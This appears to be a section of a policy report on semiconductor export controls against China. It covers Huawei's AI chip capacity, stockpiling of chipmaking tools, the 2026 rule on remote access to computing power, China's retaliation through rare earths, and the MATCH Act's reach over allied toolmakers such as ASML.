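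Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 of the 1.5 million accelerators use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. About 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei had already stockpiled or smugglers had already brought in, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The stockpile should run out this year, so the projection for 2028 is barely higher than the estimate for 2026.

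Huawei bought better parts whenever it could get them, which is the best evidence that the controls themselves, and not just Chinese inexperience, hold it back. Its 910C contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and in 2024 it obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo, in breach of American rules. Without the controls, it could have kept ordering such parts.

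Epoch AI infers the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result speculative. Comparing chips by arithmetic speed somewhat overstates Nvidia's advantage. Measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more when a finished model answers users, Huawei's projected share for 2028 rises from 1% to about 3%. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

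Other Chinese chip designers are in a weaker position than Huawei. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes fifteen firms competing for the same production lines. 3DTested cites a projection that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TSMC's target for its 3 nm process alone is 165,000 wafers a month.

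### What China bought, and when

China's purchases of chipmaking machines rose after the controls began. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, uses sales data the committee obtained from the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. Their Chinese customers spent $38 billion in 2024, which was 39% of the five companies' revenue and 66% more than in 2022, the year the American rules began. That increase implies spending of about $23 billion in 2022.

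Part of the increase was stockpiling. Buyers have time to stockpile when governments negotiate a rule for months and then announce a starting date. In October 2023, a month after the Dutch rule took effect and as Washington tightened its own, China imported $4.3 billion of chipmaking equipment, 80% more than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions*. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, traced a surge in imports from the Netherlands to ASML's machines, which cost tens of millions of euros each. Chinese firms also accumulated about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before the American restrictions on it took effect, by Epoch AI's count.

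The three big American chip toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. Yet China's imports of chip tools shipped from the United States fell by more than 34% in 2025 to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis republished in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. The toolmakers have moved production to Singapore and Malaysia, and Chinese customs officers record where a machine was shipped from, not who designed it. Imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion.

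The boom now seems to be fading. TechInsights' *Equipment Import Growth Slows but Concentrates in Major Fab Locations* (2026) describes slower import growth. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports that ASML expected China's share of its revenue to drop from 29% in 2025 to around 20% in 2026. Tokyo Electron expected a drop from over 40% to about 35%.

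That decline doesn't prove that the controls are finally working. A fab that bought three years' worth of machines in advance will buy fewer afterwards, whatever the rules are. Prices and demand also affect the totals. Chinese memory makers, for example, are expanding because of a worldwide memory shortage. Customs totals also combine machines for 7 nm processors with machines for the simple chips in washing machines. Trade data can show that buyers rushed to beat a deadline, because the timing is so distinctive, but they are poor evidence of how much the controls slowed SMIC. Teardowns and output estimates are much better evidence of that.

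### What the gaps between the rules let through

The House committee found that the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers greatly increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its rules for American toolmakers. ASML sold more than half of its immersion DUV machines to China in 2024. Most of these sales were legal because many DUV models were off limits only to particular Chinese fabs. The committee wants much stricter controls and chose its emphasis accordingly, but the sales figures come from the companies themselves. It also says that it does not accuse them of breaking the law.

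Some of the gaps were in the American controls. When the Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List in 2020, it adopted a permissive licensing policy and kept approving equipment sales. Listed companies can also avoid the restrictions by buying through firms that aren't listed. The committee thinks Lam Research may have shifted some sales in 2023 and 2024 from listed firms to newer Chinese companies acting for them, which Washington restricted only later. Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List can't buy American components, but a former Commerce Department official told Nikkei Asia that European and Japanese suppliers can replace many of them, which would let the toolmakers keep operating while American suppliers lose sales.

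Servicing may now matter more than new sales, because SMIC already owns the machines it uses for N+3. Unlike their American competitors, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, and they keep staff permanently at customers' sites to calibrate machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think the machines would be useless within a year without this servicing. A bill before Congress aims to stop the companies from providing it.

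ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful, because most of the engineers are Chinese, hired locally, and would still be there if their employers left. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser light source, which usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan, and it isn't clear how well a Chinese supplier such as RSLaser could fill in. Chinese etching and deposition machines are good enough that a fab could probably get by with them, but Chinese lithography machines are not, so a real cut-off of lithography parts could set advanced Chinese production back by years.

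### Renting chips abroad

For AI developers, the largest gap in the controls was cloud access. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed an American licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet. Hutong Research estimated that overseas data centres came to supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms (cited in Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026).

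The United States moved to close this gap on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts for 15,832 units, and the limit is about 760 H100s. A Chinese start-up can still rent enough chips for a modest service,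 but training a leading model takes tens of thousands.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because US officials worry that chips sold there end up in China. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt.

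Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data-centre plans. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI is already late with its next flagship model, and the rule could push the release into 2027.

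These are forecasts made within days of the rule, some by people with an interest in seeing it softened. Chips are also not the only cause of delay. One of the sources attributed Z.AI's lateness partly to American companies preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Still, the amounts involved are large. Kok and colleagues report that before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese firms' overseas capacity would grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase is twice what Huawei is likely to produce in 2026.

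Beijing has made the shortage worse, so not all of it is due to American policy. The American licence terms of January 2026, set out in the Federal Register (2026), allow approved sales to China of up to half the volume of the same product sold in the United States. Nvidia received some licences for its H200 but has since stopped shipping the chip, and China withheld approval for about 600,000 of them waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. Chinese officials evidently think a protected market for Chinese chips is worth a few years of shortage.

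### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

That choice by Beijing is closely related to the main objection to the controls, which is that they help Chinese toolmakers. China's government had long been willing to spend money on a domestic chip industry, but its toolmakers lacked customers, because a fab that could buy from Applied Materials had little reason to risk its yield on a Chinese machine. The controls gave fabs a reason to buy Chinese machines. Toolmakers learn from how their machines perform in use and improve them, and foreign suppliers may never win the business back.

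There is good evidence that Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly. Revenue at Naura, the largest, was 6 billion yuan in 2020 and 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to KrASIA. The House committee puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 6% in 2020 and 14% in 2023. By September 2026 it had reached 23% of the money Chinese firms spent on new equipment and 35% of the machines installed, as 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, reports from figures by a Chinese research firm. (The gap between the two numbers probably reflects the lower price of Chinese machines and the lack of a Chinese rival to ASML's expensive ones.)

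In Chinese state media, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) cites observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules, and an expert quoted by the Global Times says Japan's controls have backfired on Japanese industry. Investors also seem to expect the shift to continue. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that shares in Chinese chip suppliers jumped after the November rule. Company results are weaker evidence of the shift than they look. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the memory maker CXMT had seven times as much revenue in the third quarter as a year earlier, but that its chief executive attributed this partly to higher memory prices.

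Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to do this anyway. A state roadmap from 2015, seven years before the broad American rules, called for Chinese immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The House committee estimates that the government's main chip fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds. The market shares partly support the defenders' claim. If the figures are comparable, which is uncertain, Chinese toolmakers gained eight percentage points in the three years to 2023 and nine in the three years after, so their growth did not accelerate sharply. But the earlier period was also affected by American restrictions, because by 2020 Washington had already restricted Huawei and was about to list SMIC.

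China's self-reliance has advanced least where it matters most. The country missed its target for immersion DUV lithography and still has no commercially viable machine of its own. Chinese fabs also keep buying foreign equipment whenever they can, which suggests that they consider the domestic versions inferior.

As critics argue, the controls probably gave Chinese toolmakers customers they would otherwise have had to wait for, but defenders are right that this has not yet produced many AI chips. Someone who expects the next three or four years of AI development to be decisive can accept a stronger Chinese equipment industry in the 2030s as a consequence of the controls, while someone who expects a long competition has more reason to regret it.

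### China's counter-measures

China has retaliated mainly with raw materials. In August 2023, weeks after the Netherlands and Japan announced their controls, it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. It banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington restricted HBM. In April 2025 it added licences for seven rare earths, this time in response to American tariffs. Magnets ran short within weeks. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki interrupted production of its Swift.

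Beijing took its most ambitious step on 9 October 2025, when it announced rules that resembled America's. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and Beijing would have reviewed applications connected with advanced chips individually. Ten days earlier, the United States had issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, making it harder for listed firms to buy through subsidiaries.

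Both sides then backed down under a truce in November 2025. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, while China suspended its October measures and promised general licences to export rare earths, gallium and germanium to American users and their suppliers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. China thus used its hold on minerals to reopen, at least for a year, one of the gaps the House committee had complained about.

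The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, grew out of the same rule. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. Because Wingtech was on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule threatened to cut off Nexperia too. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself power to block decisions at the company, saying it feared the loss of technology and production to China. Beijing responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips.

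Honda had to halt a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. China began to let shipments through again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, but Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese arms kept fighting over wafer supplies. No one has a reliable total of what these episodes cost. The visible damage was to carmakers, which ran short of chips many generations behind anything the coalition restricts. The coalition's own fabs could not replace those chips at short notice.

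## US jurisdiction over foreign-made tools and the MATCH Act

ASML assembles its immersion DUV machines in the Netherlands, so a Chinese fab buys one from a Dutch seller under a Dutch licence. The United States can still forbid the sale because it claims extraterritorial jurisdiction over some foreign goods, meaning that it applies its own law to what people do in other countries. Many governments do this in a few fields, such as bribery and terrorism, usually because the offender is one of their citizens or the harm reaches their territory. American export law is unusual because its jurisdiction depends on the product. It can apply to any machine that contains American parts or was made with American technology, wherever the machine is and whoever owns it.

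The United States has so far mostly refrained from applying its export controls to tools made by its closest allies. The MATCH Act, which Congress may pass in December 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would end that restraint for any ally that doesn't adopt equivalent controls.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The US Commerce Department relies on two rules. The de minimis rule concerns what is inside a product. It brings a foreign product under American export law if the American share of its value is high enough:

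US share = value of controlled American content / value of the finished product

American content counts as controlled only if it would need an American licence for that destination, so an ordinary bolt doesn't count. The threshold is normally 25% for China, and it is 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran. For some products the department has lowered it to zero, so a single controlled American part is enough to bring the product under US jurisdiction.

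The foreign direct product rule covers certain foreign goods because of how they were made, even if they contain nothing American. It applies to goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. A processor from a Taiwanese fab may have no American material in it, but the fab almost certainly etched or inspected it with American machines. The rule dates from 1959 and stayed narrow for decades. In 2020 the Commerce Department rewrote it to cut Huawei off from foreign foundries, and it has since added versions for Russia, for AI chips and supercomputers, and for chipmaking equipment. Each version combines a test of how the product was made with a test of where it is going or who will use it.

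Suppose ASML sells one of its older immersion machines for €60 million to a Chinese fab that makes 7 nm chips. The light source comes from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, and the controlled American parts are worth €6 million. (These prices are invented.) The American share is 10%, which is below 25%, so under the ordinary de minimis rule the machine is outside American law and ASML needs only a Dutch licence.

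In October 2023 the Commerce Department set the threshold at zero for two such models when the buyer was an advanced fab. The light source alone then brought the whole machine under American law. But the zero threshold would not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The Dutch government did so in September 2024, and the licensing decision moved back to The Hague.

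The foreign direct product rule can cover the same machine on different grounds. Under the December 2024 version, a listed lithography machine can fall under American law because of the many chips inside it, since nearly every fab in the world uses some American equipment. ASML could replace the light source and every other American part with European ones, and the machine could still be covered. ASML's machines are outside the rule today because the Netherlands is exempt.

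The United States can enforce these rules abroad because foreign companies need the American market and American suppliers. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also bar a company from receiving American goods. This would hurt ASML far more than a fine, because it would lose the light sources it makes in San Diego.

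### The exemption of December 2024

In December 2024, the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. One version covered listed machines bound for China and other arms-embargoed countries, and another covered equipment going to certain Chinese companies on the Entity List. The department exempted shipments from just over 30 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. These countries either had comparable controls or were close partners that the department expected to adopt them.

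The exemption left out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. It depends on where a machine ships from, not who owns the company, so an American toolmaker that exports a listed machine from Malaysia is not exempt. China's imports of chip tools from Malaysia still grew in 2025, presumably because the rule applies only to listed machines and listed buyers.

Japan and the Netherlands received the exemption as a reward for cooperating, and it left them free to write rules looser than US rules in some respects, most importantly on servicing.

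The exemption is a regulation, so the Commerce Department could withdraw it without asking Congress. The MATCH Act would set a deadline for officials to use that power, so they could no longer negotiate indefinitely, but it would give the executive branch little new power.

### What the MATCH Act would require

MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. One co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, chairs the House committee whose report on toolmakers' sales to China supplied much of the evidence for the bill. Two House texts are public. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is the bill as introduced, and its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*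 (2026) is a replacement that Baumgartner offered less than three weeks later.

| Provision | As introduced, 2 April | Substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Official review of equipment and facilities | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
| Licence applications for exports | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
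| Servicing in restricted facilities | Licence required; policy of denial | Licence required |
| Chinese companies named | 15 | None; refers to an earlier law |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Under the substitute, the Commerce and State Departments would first draw up two lists. The first list would contain "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that no country of concern makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any others the State Department designates from an existing list. The second list would contain restricted facilities, including Chinese fabs that make advanced chips and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment.

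American diplomats would meanwhile ask each ally that makes such equipment to adopt two kinds of control. Countrywide controls would stop listed machines from going anywhere in China. Facility controls would stop any product subject to American export law, listed or not, from going to a restricted fab or toolmaker, and would require a licence to service equipment there. An ally could use different legal means if they had "the same practical effect".

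After 240 days the departments would have to tell Congress which of these allies, if any, had not complied. The Commerce Department would then have to extend American controls to those allies' exports and to servicing. It could do so directly, through the foreign direct product rule, or indirectly, by attaching conditions to the American components inside the machines. It would also write to the chief executives of the affected foreign companies, setting out their obligations and the penalties.

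The officials could extend the deadline once, by 60 days, but only if an ally was already taking verifiable steps to adopt the controls. Once an ally complied, the officials could remove the American controls on its exports. If the ally later weakened its rules or began approving too many licences, the officials would have to restore the controls within 60 days. If the president signed these terms into law on 20 December 2026, allies would have until 17 August 2027, or until 16 October with the extension. The bill as introduced would have given them until 19 May.

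Both texts exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China as long as they remain foreign-owned. The exemption covers Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory plants and TSMC's fabs there, so South Korea and Taiwan have less reason than the Netherlands to oppose the bill.

The substitute is less strict than the original. The original restricted every facility that Huawei, SMIC or the foundry Hua Hong had ever owned, along with those of companies that had a joint research agreement with them. The substitute drops the research partners and no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, although any fab of theirs that makes advanced chips would still be covered. It also sets no general policy of refusing licences for servicing. However, one of its reporting clauses requires officials to certify that servicing applications get "the same standard" of review, which could be read as restoring a presumption of denial.

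The two versions are probably closer on lithography than they look. The original covered all immersion DUV machines, whatever their precision. The substitute refers to a category in the US control list but omits one of the category's technical parameters, which seems intended to cover the same machines.

### From separate bill to defence bill

Most bills introduced in Congress never reach a vote, so sponsors like to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July lawmakers were moving to add three export control measures to it, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in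 *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes the endorsement as the last approval the package needed. On the same day, Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls. The hearing took place amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. American prosecutors allege that a Chinese executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China.

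The scandal concerns chip smuggling, which the MATCH Act would not stop, but it made lawmakers more willing to vote for any China chip measure. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports a survey, cited in the Act's favour, in which 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. The survey questions IANS describes were about chips and technology exports in general, and respondents who want to withhold Nvidia's best chips may have no view on whether Washington should overrule the Dutch on older lithography machines.

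The act's place in the defense bill still looked uncertain on the morning of 8 December, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the proposal too broad and thought it might have to wait until the next year. Later that day the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the MATCH Act among the bill's contents and reports that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the House could vote that same week.

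On 9 December 2026 the act was part of the negotiated defence bill but not yet law. The negotiators may have changed its deadlines and definitions, so the terms before Congress may differ from both House texts. The substitute is the later of the two, and its longer deadline shows how far the main sponsor was willing to move within three weeks.

### The case for pressing allies

The supporters' argument has four premises:

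1. Gaps in allied controls help China make advanced chips.
2. American companies lose sales to allied competitors that face looser rules.
3. Diplomacy alone will not close the gaps.
4. If Washington threatens to apply its own law, allies will comply and will not find ways around it.

ASML's sales to China and the servicing of machines in advanced Chinese fabs are good evidence that the gaps help China. The Dutch government says the existing rules are enough, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary", according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The Netherlands already requires export licenses for the better immersion machines, and many Chinese buyers use the older ones to make simple chips for cars and appliances.

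The problem with this reply is that a fab can use the same machine to make both simple and advanced chips. An older immersion machine that prints 28 nm chips can also print layers of a 7 nm chip through multiple patterning, though more slowly, and Dutch officials have little control over which it prints once it is in China. Countrywide controls would avoid this problem because they would apply regardless of what a fab intends to make, but they would also stop sales to fabs that make only simple chips.

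The gaps matter much less for deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers already offer usable machines. The act's definition of chokepoint equipment would in principle leave such machines out, because it excludes anything that China makes well and in volume. But the substitute adds two whole categories of the American control list "at a minimum", whether or not China makes its own version. That list is broader than it would need to be to restrict only what China can't replace.

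The argument about lost sales applies better to Japan than to the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research, so a Chinese fab that can't buy an American etching machine may well buy a Japanese one. ASML's main products have no American competitor. If Washington stopped ASML from selling an immersion machine to SMIC, no American company would win the order, and Applied Materials might lose business, because a fab without lithography machines needs fewer other machines.

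The act therefore has both benefits and drawbacks for the American toolmakers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have argued for years that controls on American sellers alone hand business to foreign competitors. The act would address that complaint, but it would also tighten the rules for their own large sales in China. The substitute adds two clauses that look designed to reassure them. One bars officials from using the extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The other provides that nothing in the act directs officials to impose American controls that allied controls do not match in practice.

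Four years of talks still haven't produced a common rule on servicing, which supporters of the MATCH Act can cite in its favor. Opponents can point out that Japan, the Netherlands and the EU all tightened their rules over the same period. These allies usually acted after Washington, however, and went less far.

The dates of the first round give some idea of whether the act's deadlines are realistic. After the three governments reached their understanding on 27 January 2023, Japan took 177 days to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands took 217. Both would have met a 240-day deadline but missed a 150-day one. But the act's deadline starts running before any understanding is reached. Japan took 289 days from the American rules of October 2022 and the Netherlands took 329, so Japan would have needed the 60-day extension and the Netherlands would have missed even the extended deadline.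 A government that agreed with Washington from the first day could comply with the substitute, but one that wanted to bargain first would probably run out of time.

An eight-month deadline gives Chinese buyers plenty of time to stockpile, as they did before earlier controls took effect. The substitute requires officials who grant an extension to explain what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but it does not require this for the first 240 days.

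Washington has also weakened its case in these talks by approving sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A Dutch minister could fairly ask why his country's largest technology company should lose revenue while Nvidia gains it. The AI Overwatch Act would partly address this objection if it passed in the same package, although Faisal notes that it targets Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200.

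### Would allies comply?

The best precedent suggests that allies would adopt controls equivalent to those of the US. After Washington claimed jurisdiction over ASML's two older models in 2023, the Dutch government added them to its own control list within a year. It evidently preferred a Dutch restriction to an American one. The MATCH Act relies on the same preference, because an ally that adopts equivalent controls can again make its own licensing decisions.

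Compliance would also be hard to avoid. In principle, ASML could design American parts out of its machines, as some Chinese companies have tried to do, but that would take years. It also wouldn't be enough, because both House texts also cover any machine containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, and no supplier could easily offer ASML chips designed and made without it.

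The cost to ASML would be considerable but not crippling. IO+ puts Chinese customers at about one-fifth of the company's net revenue. According to ABC News, the investment research firm Morningstar estimates that the act puts €5 billion to €7 billion of sales at risk, or 15% to 21% of ASML's 2025 total of €32.7 billion. An earlier IO+ article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), gives a figure of up to $9 billion. Morningstar added that demand is strong enough that ASML could redirect most of the affected machines to other customers.

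Redirecting machines to other buyers works best while chipmakers everywhere are short of them, as they are in 2026. It wouldn't replace the income from servicing machines already in China, and it would leave ASML more exposed when the current boom ends. The Dutch government's economic argument is therefore stronger than it looks from this year's order book, though it concerns the later 2020s.

Japan faces a similar choice, with more companies involved. IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as firms the act could affect. Tokyo Electron gets a much larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, and a servicing ban would also hurt it badly.

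The supporters' argument is weakest where export controls depend on an ally's willing cooperation as well as its formal compliance. The controls need customs officers who check shipments, intelligence services that share the names of front companies, and licensing officials who refuse doubtful applications. A government that adopted a rule only to escape American jurisdiction could meet its formal requirements and do little else. The substitute would let Washington restore its controls if an ally's licensing practice became too lenient, but American officials would first have to notice. The Dutch government has signed Pax Silica and tightened its control list several times without such a law, so the threat of American jurisdiction risks some existing goodwill in exchange for stricter rules.

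### The sovereignty objection

The Dutch object mainly on grounds of sovereignty, not money. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, argues that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies export to China. He and Jetten had both promised to do everything in their power to stop the act, and on 9 December Sjoerdsma left for Washington to lobby against it. The European Commission has taken the same position. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said at the start of December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another, IO+ reports.

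European governments challenged US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods in 1982, in a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline. That June, President Reagan extended American sanctions on the pipeline to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. The European Community protested that this violated international law, which generally lets a state regulate its own territory and nationals. It argued that containing American technology did not give a product American nationality. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts. In September, a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American firm, to deliver equipment meant for the Soviet Union despite the American ban. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

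The United States has greatly expanded its claim of jurisdiction since then. The foreign direct product rule now exists in about ten versions, and the MATCH Act would go further. Both House texts apply to any item that "is or can be made subject to" American export regulations, so the Commerce Department would decide how far the law reached. They also presume that the chips inside a foreign machine have an American connection unless the exporter proves otherwise. A company that disagreed would have little recourse in American courts, because both texts keep export controls exempt from the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review.

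Defenders of American jurisdiction reasonably answer that nobody forces foreign companies to use American technology, and that those that buy American parts accept the conditions attached to them. In their view, the United States can control what happens to American components while the Netherlands remains free to decide what Dutch companies export.

This answer is convincing when a large part of a machine is American. At a threshold of 25%, the machine is at least plausibly a partly American product. The answer is much less convincing at a threshold of zero, where one controlled part worth a few hundred dollars would give Washington a veto over a machine worth tens of millions. It fails almost completely when the connection is a chip that a Taiwanese fab made with an American tool, because every advanced machine needs such chips, so the company cannot realistically refuse the conditions.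 A supporter can still defend the act as a necessary use of power in a dangerous competition, but that is a different argument, which depends on how much the extra controls would slow China down.

The EU could respond with either of two laws. The first, the blocking statute of 1996, forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws, and the Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to its list. When the EU added the Iran sanctions that President Trump restored in 2018, most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. ASML would face a worse dilemma, because it would have to either obey Washington and break European law or disobey and lose its American components.

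The newer option is the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, which allows the EU to answer economic pressure with tariffs or limits on public contracts, services and investment. It defines coercion as a foreign government's use or threat of trade measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. The MATCH Act fits that definition fairly well. But a qualified majority of member states would have to agree that coercion had taken place, and investigation and negotiation could easily take longer than the 240 days. Europe's strongest countermeasure would be to withhold ASML's EUV machines, which American fabs can't get anywhere else. That would hurt ASML and its customers first, so the threat isn't very credible.

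Beijing also opposes the act. In July it denounced the plan to put the three measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow. A 2021 law lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out foreign sanctions against them, so a Chinese fab might sue ASML in a Chinese court for ending a service contract. The more serious danger for allies is that China would cut off exports they need, as it did with rare earths and in the Nexperia dispute.

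## Where TSMC makes its most advanced chips

If Taiwan were cut off, a TSMC fab abroad could still supply chips, but only the kinds it can make. As of December 2026, TSMC makes all its 2 nm and 3 nm chips in Taiwan. The most advanced process it runs abroad is 4 nm, in Arizona.

### Four meanings of localisation

A government that wants to move chipmaking into its own country may mean wafer fabrication, packaging, process research or suppliers. TSMC has all four together only in Taiwan.

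TSMC makes wafers in Taiwan, Arizona, Kumamoto, Nanjing and Shanghai, and output in Arizona is now large. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Apple says the fab there is producing more than 100 million chips for it in 2026, although a single phone can contain several. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January that Arizona's defect density was almost equal to Taiwan's (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). That is good evidence that TSMC can transfer a process to another country. It is weaker evidence that Arizona could introduce a new process, because this one had already run in Taiwan for about three years.

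TSMC's advanced packaging is still in Taiwan. In 2025, TechPowerUp reported that wafers from Phoenix were sent back there for packaging, so a Blackwell processor made in Arizona had to cross the Pacific before TSMC could join it to its memory. TSMC started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and aims to offer its CoWoS packaging there before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, began building its own plant nearby in October 2025, with production due in early 2028. Capacity is also growing in Taiwan, where the packaging cluster at Chiayi, in the south, has two plants running and three more planned, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*.

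TSMC has no advanced packaging at its sites in Kumamoto, Nanjing and Shanghai, and plans none for Dresden. This lack matters little at present because these sites make simpler chips for cars, cameras and industrial machines. It would matter in Kumamoto if the second fab there, which will run a 3 nm process, made AI processors.

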